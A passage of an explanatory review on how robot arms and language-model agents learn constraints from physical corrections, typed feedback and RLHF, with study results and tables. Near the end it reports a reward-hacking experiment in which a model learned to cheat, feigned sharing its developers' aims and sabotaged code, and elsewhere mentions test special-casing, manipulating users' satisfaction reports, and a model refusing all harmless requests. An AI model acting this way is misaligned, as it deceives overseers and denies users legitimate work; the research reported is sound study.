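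Losey and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint robot arm with ten participants, all of whom had technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup in three tasks, and in each it started with one mistake: it tilted the cup, held it too high above the table, or passed over a laptop. Each participant corrected the arm both when it learned from pushes and when it used impedance control. When it learned, participants pushed with less total force and for less time, and the arm came closer to the desired path. They rated how well the robot understood them at 5.10 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.70 for impedance control.

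Participants did not find the learning robot any more predictable (4.70 against 4.90). One said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode". The researchers had chosen the correct behaviour and shown it to everyone beforehand, so the study measures how well people can convey a constraint they already have in mind, not whether they would notice a breach.

### Changes the person did not intend

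Each task in that study had only one feature to correct, so the robot could not learn about the wrong one. When there are more features, a person pushing an arm with seven joints will nearly always change one of them by accident. The robot then learns from that change too, which Losey and colleagues call unintended learning. In the example above, a user who notices that the first correction has made the robot carry cups low can make a second correction to undo this, lifting the cup from 0.3 back to 0.6, which returns the height weight to 0.3 + (0.3 − 0.6) = 0.

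Their remedy is to assume that each push is meant to correct only one feature. The robot finds the feature that changed most and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, closeness changed by 0.7 and height by 0.3, so the new weights are (0.7, 0) and the robot learns nothing about height. The remedy fails when the accidental change is the larger one. If the push had reduced closeness by only 0.2 and height by 0.3, the robot would have learned to carry cups low and learned nothing about the laptop.

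The two versions behaved identically when a simulated person corrected the robot perfectly. When the person was clumsy and tended to pull the cup towards their own body, the average number of time steps in which they had to correct the robot was 5.24 for the original version and 3.56 for the one-feature version.

A second study, with 12 people, produced mixed results. The robot could learn weights for the cup's height and tilt. Both weights started out wrong in one task, and only the height weight did in the other. In both tasks, the one-feature version made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. When both weights were wrong, it also ended up closer to the correct ones. When only the height weight was wrong, it protected the tilt weight better but learned the height weight less accurately than the original version. This is surprising because the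 task seems to suit a method that assumes one mistake. It happened possibly because participants often tilted the cup while lowering it, and the robot ignored the height whenever the tilt was the bigger change. The two versions did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people had to push.

### Corrections that no known feature explains

Both versions assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person cares about. Suppose the person pushes the arm away from a games console, but the robot has features only for laptops and cup height. The update still runs, and it changes the weights of whichever of those features the push happened to affect.

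Most methods fix β, the person's reliability in the formula of Jeon and colleagues, in advance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate β together with the weights, so that it can detect when it may have misunderstood the person. If some set of weights makes the input look sensible, the robot gives those weights a high β. If the input looks like a poor choice under every set of weights, the robot can explain it only as nearly random behaviour, so β is low for all of them. Bobu and colleagues take this as a sign that the robot's features are incomplete. They keep the overall size of the weights fixed, because doubling all the weights and halving β would otherwise give the same predictions.

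Full demonstrations illustrate the idea, although the same reasoning applies to pushes. A robot that moves cups to a table has features for efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. A computer-generated path that stays as close to the table as possible gives the robot high confidence in the correct weights. A person's imperfect attempt at the same path still points to the correct weights, with somewhat lower confidence. If the person instead demonstrates a path that keeps the cup away from their body, for which the robot has no feature, the robot's belief settles on the lowest values of β and spreads almost evenly over all the weights.

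Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could either stop and ask or ignore the correction and carry on. For a constraint, asking is usually better, because a robot that ignores the correction avoids learning something false but will pass over the console again on the next trip.

A missing feature does not always lower the robot's confidence. If the push away from the console also lowers the cup, the robot can explain it quite well as a preference for keeping the cup low. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect it to grow with the number of features, since a model with more features can explain almost any single input. It would take many varied corrections to show that no single explanation fits them all.

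### Using only the direction of a nudge

How far a person pushes a robot arm depends on their strength and the arm's stiffness, as well as on what they want. Xie, Zhang and colleagues therefore use only the direction of the correction in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024). Their method also learns a limit on the robot's behaviour instead of a penalty that a short enough route could outweigh.

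The robot uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans a short stretch ahead, takes the first step and plans again. It considers a path safe if a weighted sum of features stays below zero, and the weights are what it has to learn. At first any weights within a large box are possible. Each nudge then removes some of them, under two assumptions:

- **The nudge is an improvement.** It points, on average, towards paths that are better for the task or further from the limit. The closer the robot is to the limit, the more safety counts in this comparison. The robot discards all weights under which the nudge would have made things worse.
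- **The nudge comes in time.** The robot's current plan has not yet crossed the limit. The robot discards all weights under which that plan was already unsafe.

For example, if a user nudges the arm away from the laptop and towards the edge of the table, the first assumption rules out roughly the weights that make the edge more dangerous than the laptop.

Each assumption cuts the space of possible weights along a flat boundary. The robot acts on a guess at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining space. The first cut always passes through the current guess, so it can't remove only a small corner. Xie and colleagues prove that with r weights each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume. Ten corrections therefore leave less than a thousandth of the original space with two weights, but could leave about 35% with ten.

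In a simulated task with two weights, the method needed 11.8 corrections on average. A method that also used the size of each correction needed 240. The simulated person always nudged in a helpful direction, so Xie and colleagues also recruited 15 people for three tasks:

| Task | Trials per person | Successful trials | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone flying through a gate | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
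| Simulated arm reaching through a slot | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water into a sink as it moves | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

Failures mostly came from nudges in the wrong direction, which can discard the correct weights. Later cuts cannot bring those weights back. Xie and colleagues suggest loosening the cuts or screening out suspicious corrections, but they tested neither.

A late nudge can cause the same problem. If the user reacts only when the glass is already above the laptop, the robot infers from the second assumption that this position was still acceptable, and it discards the constraint the user is trying to teach.

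The method can sometimes detect that it has failed. If the correct weights lie outside the original box, the robot's guesses drift towards the edge of the box. In one such test, the algorithm stopped after seven corrections and reported a problem.

The drone also learned only the part of the constraint that people had corrected. Its targets were higher than the gate, so it kept hitting the top edge, and participants kept nudging it down. On average, the limit it learned matched the top of the gate and left out the bottom. Xie and colleagues expect that the drone would crash if it had to reach a target below the gate. Demonstrations also fail to teach limits that nobody approaches, but corrections depend on the robot's mistakes, so a user who wants to teach the bottom edge has to give the drone a low target.

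### Reading several corrections together

A single push often can't correct everything a robot is doing wrong. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of a table. The user wants the arms to move the bag to the dry side without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push therefore moves one arm towards the dry side but deforms the bag. The second moves the other arm the same way and restores the bag's shape.

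A robot that interprets the first push in isolation will infer that the user does not mind a squashed bag. Suppose bag deformation has a cost weight of zero and the first push increases deformation by 0.2. With a step size of 1, the new weight is −0.2, so the robot now prefers to deform the bag. The second push may cancel this, but until then the robot plans with the wrong preference.

Waiting for the final path avoids that mistake, but the robot then learns nothing until the task is over. Even the final path may contain stretches where the bag was out of shape because the user was busy with the other arm.

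Each time Li and colleagues' robot receives a new correction, it considers all the corrections so far. For each candidate objective, it adds up the rewards of the successive corrected paths, giving recent ones more weight, and subtracts the effort of the pushes. It then compares this total with the best total that the same number of pushes could have achieved under that objective. If the user did not care about the bag's shape, the second push would have been partly wasted, so the robot infers that the user probably does care.

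Nine people corrected two real robot arms in this task, five times each, and the robot had to pick the correct objective out of three. It was right 82% of the time when it treated the corrections as a sequence, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31%, no better than guessing, when it treated each push separately. In an online experiment with 15 people, using only the final path worked about as well as using the sequence when there was one simulated robot, but much worse when there were two. The sequence seems to matter most when fixing one thing temporarily spoils another. The three candidate objectives were supplied in advance, which makes identifying the right one much easier than finding weights from scratch.

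Typed corrections can depend on each other in the same way. A developer might write "don't touch the configuration file" and, ten minutes later, "you can change the timeout in there". The second message is an exception to the ban, but read alone it could look like permission to edit the whole file.

### Typed corrections and edited drafts

A verbal correction can specify what a physical push leaves ambiguous. "Keep drinks away from the laptop" names both objects, so the robot doesn't have to guess whether the correction was about closeness to the laptop or about height. But people rarely say which other situations a correction applies to, and language models tend to apply it too broadly.

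In *RLVF* (2024), Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." When they added such a sentence to a model's prompt, the model also changed its behaviour where the feedback was irrelevant. To reduce this, they had a model generate example requests to which the feedback applied and others to which it did not. They then trained the model to follow the feedback on the first set and stay close to its original behaviour on the second. The trained model followed the feedback about as well as a prompted one and overgeneralised 30% less.

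That method changes the model for each piece of feedback. Later systems more often store what they learn outside the model, where they can revise it and look it up. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues did this for edited drafts in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024). A language model compares its draft with the user's edited version and writes a short description of the preference behind the changes. For a new document, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar earlier documents and combines them. The scope of a preference therefore depends on which documents count as similar. In tests with a simulated user, this method required less editing than the alternatives.

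An edit is ambiguous in the same way as a push. Someone who shortens an email and removes a joke may object to the length, the joke or both. An edit also applies only to the draft, not to how the system produced it, so it can't correct an agent for reading a confidential file while writing.

### Turning a correction into a lasting rule

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, built a system that makes typed corrections of coding agents last. It sits alongside the agent and doesn't retrain the underlying model. After each message from the user, it first decides whether there is anything to learn. If there might be, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected and what remains acceptable, and it has to support its interpretation with exact quotations from the user's message. It then decides whether the requirement should persist and where it applies:

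| What the user types | What TellOnce does |
|---|---|
| "Refactor this file" | Learns nothing, because this is just a task |
| "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" | Leaves the rule library alone, because the limit is temporary |
| "In this project, do not add new dependencies" | Stores a rule for this project |
| "Be detailed this time" (after an earlier request to be concise) | Keeps the old rule and makes an exception for now |
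| "From now on, be more detailed" | Changes the old rule |

If the meaning or scope remains unclear, TellOnce does not create a rule. Otherwise, it compares the new requirement with its existing rules and may revise one, replace one, or add an exception to one. It removes a requirement only when the user explicitly takes it back.

The next step is to prepare a check. This is a small program if the rule is simple and applies everywhere, such as a word limit, or written criteria for a language model to apply if the rule needs interpretation. Suppose a user says, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." The check compares the edited file with the earlier version. It allows a comment to be reworded, but fails the edit if the workaround remains and the reason for it is gone. If the agent never recorded the earlier version, the result is "unknown", which does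 not count as compliance.

TellOnce tests each check before using it. It writes three to nine cases in which the agent keeps the rule, breaks it, or is in a situation where the rule doesn't apply. A separate call to a language model labels the cases without seeing the intended answers. TellOnce uses the check only if these labels match the intended answers and the check gives the right result on every case. A clear rule without a reliable check stays as written guidance for the agent.

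In later tasks, TellOnce selects the rules that seem relevant and shows them to the agent, with a reminder that the user's current instructions take precedence. It can check an action before the agent takes it, a file after the agent writes it, and a reply before the user sees it. When a check fails, TellOnce can block the action or request a revision, and the agent can appeal once with evidence.

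Zhou and colleagues tested whether the system could tell which of 192 instructions should become lasting rules. It created no rules from the 48 that applied only to the current task or the 24 that did not make clear when they applied, and it accepted 113 of the 120 that should have lasted. It got the whole decision right, including scope and trigger, for 175 of the 192. The researchers had built the instructions from 24 behaviours and eight fixed templates, so ordinary complaints are probably harder to sort.

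### Does the agent act on what it was told?

Storing a correction does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Zhou and colleagues measured the difference with about two months of one person's conversations with coding agents. They found 142 cases in which the user had corrected something the agent did, and set aside 19 of them as test tasks with 29 checks. Six models then did the tasks with the same user's preferences supplied in different ways:

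| What the agent had | Preferences kept |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Memories of past corrections, retrieved by a system called Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in words | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in words | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit criteria and checks | 70.1% |

The agents broke nearly half of the preferences in these two conditions, even though the conditions were fairly favourable because people had written and selected the rules in words. Selecting the relevant rules did not help, but adding explicit criteria and checks raised compliance by 16 points. This fits the evidence that agents often break rules they have clearly received. The percentages reflect one person's habits and complaints, and could be quite different for another user.

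A larger experiment tested the whole process, from correction to later behaviour. Three simulated users, each with a hidden list of preferences, corrected agents during a set of learning tasks. Zhou and colleagues then froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from ClawArena, where agents work with files that change over time, and from the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the agent broke at least one preference. PGMem is the best of the competing memory systems.

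| Model and tasks | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8 | 73.6 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8 | 88.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel | 56.5 | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel | 56.2 | 15.6 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel | 37.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 |

TellOnce had the fewest violations in every row, and its task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best alternative. On ClawArena, the checks cut violations by about 15 to 16 points compared with showing the agent the same selected rules as text. On the travel tasks, the text alone accounted for most of the reduction, and the checks reduced violations by at most another 2.7 points.

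Language models simulated the users in this experiment. To test how realistic they were, Zhou and colleagues compared the simulation with 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. It predicted 95% of the researchers' real objections, but identified the specific preference behind the objection only 67% of the time. The simulated preferences also seem to have been unusually demanding, since agents without memory broke at least one on almost every ClawArena question.

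The violation rate mainly counts failures to apply a rule. If TellOnce applied a rule where the user didn't want it, the mistake would often go uncounted unless it also lowered the task score. Zhou and colleagues ran a separate test that gives some idea of this risk. They increased the number of stored rules from 47 to 497 and checked which ones the system selected for 16 tasks. The share of relevant rules it found fell from 93.3% to 80.0%, and the share of selected rules that were relevant fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. An agent that a user corrects for years may therefore start to apply old corrections to tasks where they don't belong.

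### When a correction cannot help

People can correct only the breaches they notice. A user can see a robot's arm swing over a laptop, but a developer who looks only at the finished code will not see that the agent committed it before running the tests or read a confidential file while working.

A correction can also come too late. A push can save the laptop only while the glass is still upright, and "don't delete anything" is not much use once the emails have gone. Summer Yue noticed in time to object, but OpenClaw did not respond to her messages. TellOnce can block a forbidden action before it happens, but only if the user has already complained about something similar. For anything irreversible, the user needs a rule or a restriction on the agent's access from the start, because even one breach does too much harm.

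Even a timely correction may not show the robot when the constraint applies. After the push in the drink example, the robot penalises paths close to the laptop. It has not learned that the constraint concerns open drinks, so it will also take a sealed bottle or a book the long way round, and it may still carry an open glass over the games console. A user who is watching will probably correct the console mistake, but may not correct the needless detour, since it does no harm and the user may not realise that a push caused it. Corrections are therefore better at fixing a constraint the robot applies too narrowly than one it applies too broadly. The user can avoid much of this problem by adding "only with open drinks" when pushing the arm aside.

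### Silence as evidence of approval

In the formula of Jeon and colleagues, doing nothing is one of the user's options, so a user who watches the robot without intervening gives some evidence of approval. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the user would have objected if something had been wrong.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the user minds the route past the sofa. It takes that route, and the user says nothing. If a user who minded would object 90% of the time, the chance that this one minds falls to

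0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

If the user looks up on only one trip in five, the chance of an objection is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, and the same silence lowers the estimate only to 45%. Ten silent trips would lower it to about 12%, assuming the user's chance of looking up is independent on each trip. If the user is always in another room, even a thousand silent trips would not change the estimate.

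A user who is watching may also let a breach pass because correcting it isn't worth the effort. Losey and colleagues model this with a penalty for pushing the robot, and their simulated person intervenes only when the robot's error exceeds a threshold. Silence then means only that the path was tolerable, not that it was right. Some people hold back for other reasons, such as fear that a correction will disturb something that already works.

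Systems differ in how they treat a user's silence. Xie and colleagues assume that the user considered everything the robot did before an emergency stop safe, which is reasonable if the user is attentive and reacts quickly, but risky otherwise. TellOnce leaves its rules unchanged when a message contains no correction, which is safer for constraints that would be serious to miss. If it is unclear whether the sofa route is acceptable, the robot can ask, and a "yes" from someone who understood the question is stronger evidence than many trips without a correction.

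## Constraints in the human feedback that trains language models

A developer who corrects a coding agent changes how it works for one person or one project. Companies that build language models also collect feedback from annotators, who are people paid to write and judge answers, and use it to train the model itself. Whatever constraints the annotators convey, accurately or not, then affect everyone who uses the model. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI does it:

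1. Developers train the model to imitate example conversations.
2. Annotators compare or rate several answers to the same request. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would judge a new answer.
3. Developers train the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

This process uses all three channels. The annotators who judged safety for Mu and colleagues worked from written guidelines, which are stated rules. For each request, they supplied an ideal answer, which is a demonstration, and rated four answers from 1 to 7, which is a borderline form of correction, like choosing between two outputs. The model learns only from their answers and ratings, not directly from the guidelines.

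Reward models usually apply the formula of Jeon and colleagues to two answers at a time, so the more one answer outscores the other, the higher the predicted chance that an annotator prefers it. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices, so the scores can reflect only what the annotators saw. Suppose two coding agents deliver the same patch, but one committed it before running the tests. An annotator who compares the patches has no reason to prefer either, and the reward model learns to score them equally. A ranking of finished work therefore gives no direct information about how the system did the work.

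### Marking the answer or marking each step

One remedy is to have people judge the steps as well as the result. Researchers call this process supervision, and they call judging only the result outcome supervision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, defines the two kinds of reward roughly as follows:

outcome reward = 1 if a checker accepts the final answer, and 0 otherwise

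process reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where r_t is the score for step t, given the request and all the steps so far. Because the score can depend on earlier steps, a process reward can express a constraint on order. For example, a commit could score 0 if the tests have passed since the last edit and −1 if they have not.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They used school maths problems and measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a correct answer came with at least one wrong step. In an example of the second error, a model had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", but multiplied by two and got the right number.

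In the outcome-based version, the model was given five worked examples, generated its own solutions and trained on those with the right final answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Both versions produced 96 attempts at each test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. For one of the reward models, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

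| What the model learned from | How the attempt was picked | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's full solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| People's full solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
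| People's full solutions | Reward model trained on step marks | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two ways of training the model led to similar accuracy on final answers but differed in the quality of the reasoning. The reasoning figures are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure is an average over annotators. It would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

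Teaching the better reasoning took more human work. A final answer takes one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, whereas a full solution takes hundreds. Marking each step also requires annotators who understand the subject well enough to find the mistake.

A reward model trained only on final answers also learned something about whether steps were valid. Its predictions matched people's step marks 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a valid step than to work out the answer. When they used this reward model to train the outcome-based version, without any step marks, the share of correct answers that contained wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

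They warn that maths is a favourable case for feedback on outcomes, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. Many process constraints can also be broken without harming the measured outcome. For example, skipping the tests saves time and often leaves the code working, so a reward for working code gives an agent little reason to run them.

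Uesato and colleagues also give a safety argument for judging individual actions. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction could gain by steering them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, later changes in the users' preferences do not increase the reward for that action. But people must understand an action to judge it. A company can reward a chip design for using little power, but judging each decision in the design takes an expert.

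### More step marks, and what they showed

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested process supervision on harder maths problems with far more feedback. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral marks were for ambiguous steps, such as valid but subtly misleading ones, and let the researchers decide later how to treat them. The final training set had about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions.

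A reward model trained on these marks picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It did better than a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew as both had more solutions to choose from. On questions from recent science and maths exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison using identical solutions for both. Human marks would have been too expensive, so they used the large step-trained reward model to mark the solutions instead. Training on step marks still gave better results at every amount of data.

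These tests measured final answers, so they do not show how many correct solutions contained a wrong step. The researchers also used the reward models only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The study is therefore strong evidence that step marks help find correct answers. The evidence from Uesato and colleagues is noisier but bears more directly on whether step marks improve the process.

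The marks took a lot of work to collect. Annotators first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a 30-question test, and the researchers later removed those whose quality slipped too far. The researchers collected nearly 1.1 million marks but left about a quarter out of training, either because they were for quality control or because the annotator could not complete the task. To save effort, they mostly showed annotators wrong solutions that looked convincing. In a simulation, a similar selection method made the marks about 2.6 times as efficient.

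Annotators also saved effort in most of the marking by stopping at the first wrong step in each task. This makes sense in maths, where one mistake makes a solution wrong. It would work less well for process constraints, since an agent that edits a forbidden file early may also skip the tests later, and annotators would record only the first breach.

### Where the comparison stands now

Recent work mostly tries to combine outcome rewards with scores for individual steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as reliable and hard to game when the checker is trustworthy, but uninformative about which steps helped. Step scores give that information, but they usually come from a learned model, which can be biased and can be exploited by the model in training. The paper therefore tries to add step scores while keeping the reliability of the final check.

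Another approach tries to train a model to check the steps of a solution without collecting marks for each step. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reasons about a solution, predicts whether its outcome is correct, and receives a reward only if the prediction is right. Reasoning that checks the steps accurately tends to produce better predictions, so the reward also strengthens step checking.

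This works when the validity of the steps determines the outcome, but many process constraints do not meet that condition. If the robot with the stained plate wipes it only after putting the apple down, a model that predicts whether the final state passes need not detect the mistake.

Theoretical work sometimes uses "outcome supervision" to mean more than checking the final answer. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), the learner sees the total reward for a run, summed over its steps, but not the reward for each step. Breaking a constraint would lower that total, although the learner would have to work out which step was responsible. A check of the final answer alone would not register the violation. Results about supervision by total reward therefore apply to process constraints only if whoever scores the run has watched all of it.

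### How a guideline changes on its way to the model

Even an annotator who sees every step has to interpret the guidelines. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some annotators ranking answers to requests about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people in other countries. Mu and colleagues use the example to show how annotators rely on their own standards when instructions leave a gap. Fixing the problem often means relabelling old data or collecting new data.

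Annotators unavoidably have some latitude, because their guidelines contain general principles that can conflict. Buyl and colleagues, in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), compare annotators to judges, who also apply abstract principles to particular cases. They define alignment discretion as the latitude annotators have in deciding which answer is better under a set of principles. They measure how much discretion annotators have, how annotators rank conflicting principles, and how often annotators go against the principles arbitrarily.

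A study of two public sets of human judgements, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, concluded that annotators had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. A judgement that looks arbitrary might have a good reason that the study's list of principles leaves out. But the reward model receives only the judgement, not the reason, so it learns from thoughtful exceptions and careless choices in the same way. Annotators' standards can also drift as they see more outputs.

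A model can learn the wrong constraint even when each human judgement in its training data is sound. After their first training run on human safety data, Mu and colleagues found that the model refused every harmless request in their evaluation. The guidelines included an exception for harmless requests, and the annotators had instructions to collect varied answers, but the data contained too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests. The model therefore had plenty of evidence that it should refuse harmful requests but little that it shouldn't refuse harmless ones. Mu and colleagues had to fix the data before they could use it as a fair comparison.

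### Judging one rule at a time

An annotator's overall preference does not show which constraint they had in mind. Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this in Sparrow, a dialogue system they described in 2022, by having people judge answers against one rule at a time. A separate reward model estimated whether a given answer broke a given rule. According to Mu and colleagues, the method relied on more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations.

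Mu and colleagues kept the separate rules but replaced most of the human judgements with those of a language model. They split their policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". For each answer, a language model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true. Each statement also has a weight w, and the total reward is

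total reward = usual reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

The usual reward comes from a reward model trained only on how helpful answers are. Suppose a user asks for help with a crime, "refuses" has a weight of 3 and "criticises the user" has a weight of −1. With some invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Answer | Usual reward | Probability that it refuses | Probability that it criticises the user | Total reward |
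|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.80 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.15 |
| Instructions for the crime | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.60 |

The usual reward alone would favour the instructions, while the total puts the three answers in the intended order. To find the weights, Mu and colleagues generated examples of good and bad answers and penalised the system whenever a better answer failed to beat a worse one by at least one point:

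penalty = max(0, 1 + total for the worse answer − total for the better answer).

Here the polite refusal leads the lecture by only 0.65, so the penalty is 0.35, and fitting might make the weight on criticism more negative. Because there are only about 20 weights, a laptop can fit them in a few minutes. If the policy changes, the developers can rewrite the statements and refit the weights without having annotators relabel thousands of answers.

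People still had to label 518 answers so that the researchers could tune the instructions for the language model that judges the statements. The smallest model tested judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

### Fewer refusals, but more unsafe answers

Mu and colleagues compared three large models. One had only helpfulness training, one also learned from human safety judgements, and one used the rule-based reward. Members of the research team, who did not know which model had produced which answer, judged the results:

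| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety judgements | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages, weighting them equally. The model trained with the rule-based reward scored highest, but the model with no safety training beat the one trained on human safety judgements. A developer who considers one dangerous answer worse than several needless refusals could reasonably rank the models differently.

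The safety gap was larger on 790 unsafe requests from a public collection of conversations. An automatic check found no forbidden content in 69.3% of answers from the helpfulness-only model, 96.0% from the model trained with the rule-based reward and 99.8% from the model trained with human judgements. The rule-based reward greatly reduced overgeneralisation but let through more forbidden content than human judgements did. The model trained with human judgements might have done better if its data had included more harmless requests, so the results compare two particular training sets more than they compare human judgements with rules.

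Most of these rules are about an answer's content and tone, which a grader can see in the finished text. To check a rule about an agent's conduct, such as asking before deleting files, a grader would need to see the agent's actions.

### Training on rules or on judgement

Developers disagree about how much of a model's behaviour they should specify in rules. Mu and colleagues favour detailed rules and criticise Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges answers by written principles, for using guidelines as general as "choose the response that is less harmful". Such a guideline leaves the model, instead of a human annotator, to decide what counts as harmful.

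Anthropic, which developed Constitutional AI, now trains its Claude models with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It mostly favours good judgement over strict rules, but acknowledges that rules make behaviour more predictable and breaches easier to identify. Rules also do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and they make it harder to talk a model into behaving badly. The document therefore retains a few hard constraints for things the model should never do. It recommends rules where mistakes would be severe, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

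The argument for relying on a model's judgement is that rules don't anticipate every situation. Following a rule rigidly can defeat its purpose, whereas a model that understands the purpose can adapt. Askell and colleagues compare this to trusting an experienced professional instead of handing them a checklist. The comparison assumes that the model's judgement is good enough to trust, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

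Their other argument is about how training generalises. Suppose developers train a model to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not help the person. Askell and colleagues worry that the model might also come to see itself as the kind of entity that puts protecting itself ahead of the person's needs, and then act that way in unrelated conversations.

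The document also covers unstated constraints. For example, a user who wants a bug fixed would not think to add that the program should stay in the same programming language. If the model notices other bugs, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If a user asks it to make the tests pass and it finds no good general solution, it should say so instead of writing code that works only for those tests. A separate rule for every such case would make a very long list.

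OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The company's deliberative alignment method trains a model on the text of written safety rules and teaches it to reason about them before it answers. People can check an answer against the written rules, but the model still has to work out how they apply to a new request. The method also reduces reliance on annotators, because the model learns from the rules themselves as well as from examples of their use.

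The choice between rules and broad principles affects how easily outsiders can hold a developer to account. An outsider would find it easier to show that a model broke a hard constraint than that it exercised poor judgement. Yuval Shany observes in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts of Anthropic's document offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules. He still considers it a meaningful contribution to transparency because it defines terms, ranks priorities and gives many examples.

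### Do narrow lessons spread?

An experiment on cheating gives evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training. The model learned to get high scores without doing what the scores were supposed to measure, which is called reward hacking.

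The model also began to misbehave in ways that the tasks had not taught. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a coding agent, it attempted sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. After further RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests, but those tests resembled the training, so they provide little evidence of how the model would behave as an agent.

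This supports the general premise of Askell and colleagues that a model can draw broad lessons from narrow training. It does not show that a well-meant rule about emotional conversations would have a similar effect, because cheating is already a form of dishonesty, while the rule is at worst overcautious. A more direct test would train copies of one model on the same rule, some with the reasons for it and some without, and compare them in situations the rule does not cover.

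The experiment also shows that training on outcomes alone can reinforce breaches of a process constraint, because an agent that special-cases the tests gets the same reward as one that fixes the program. If this reinforcement leads to the broader misbehaviour, leaving the constraint unenforced can cause harm well beyond the original task.

### When the penalty falls on the explanation

Developers can try to prevent shortcuts by penalising them during training, but the penalty has to target the right thing. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may mention a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to safety for the model. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty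 for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning.

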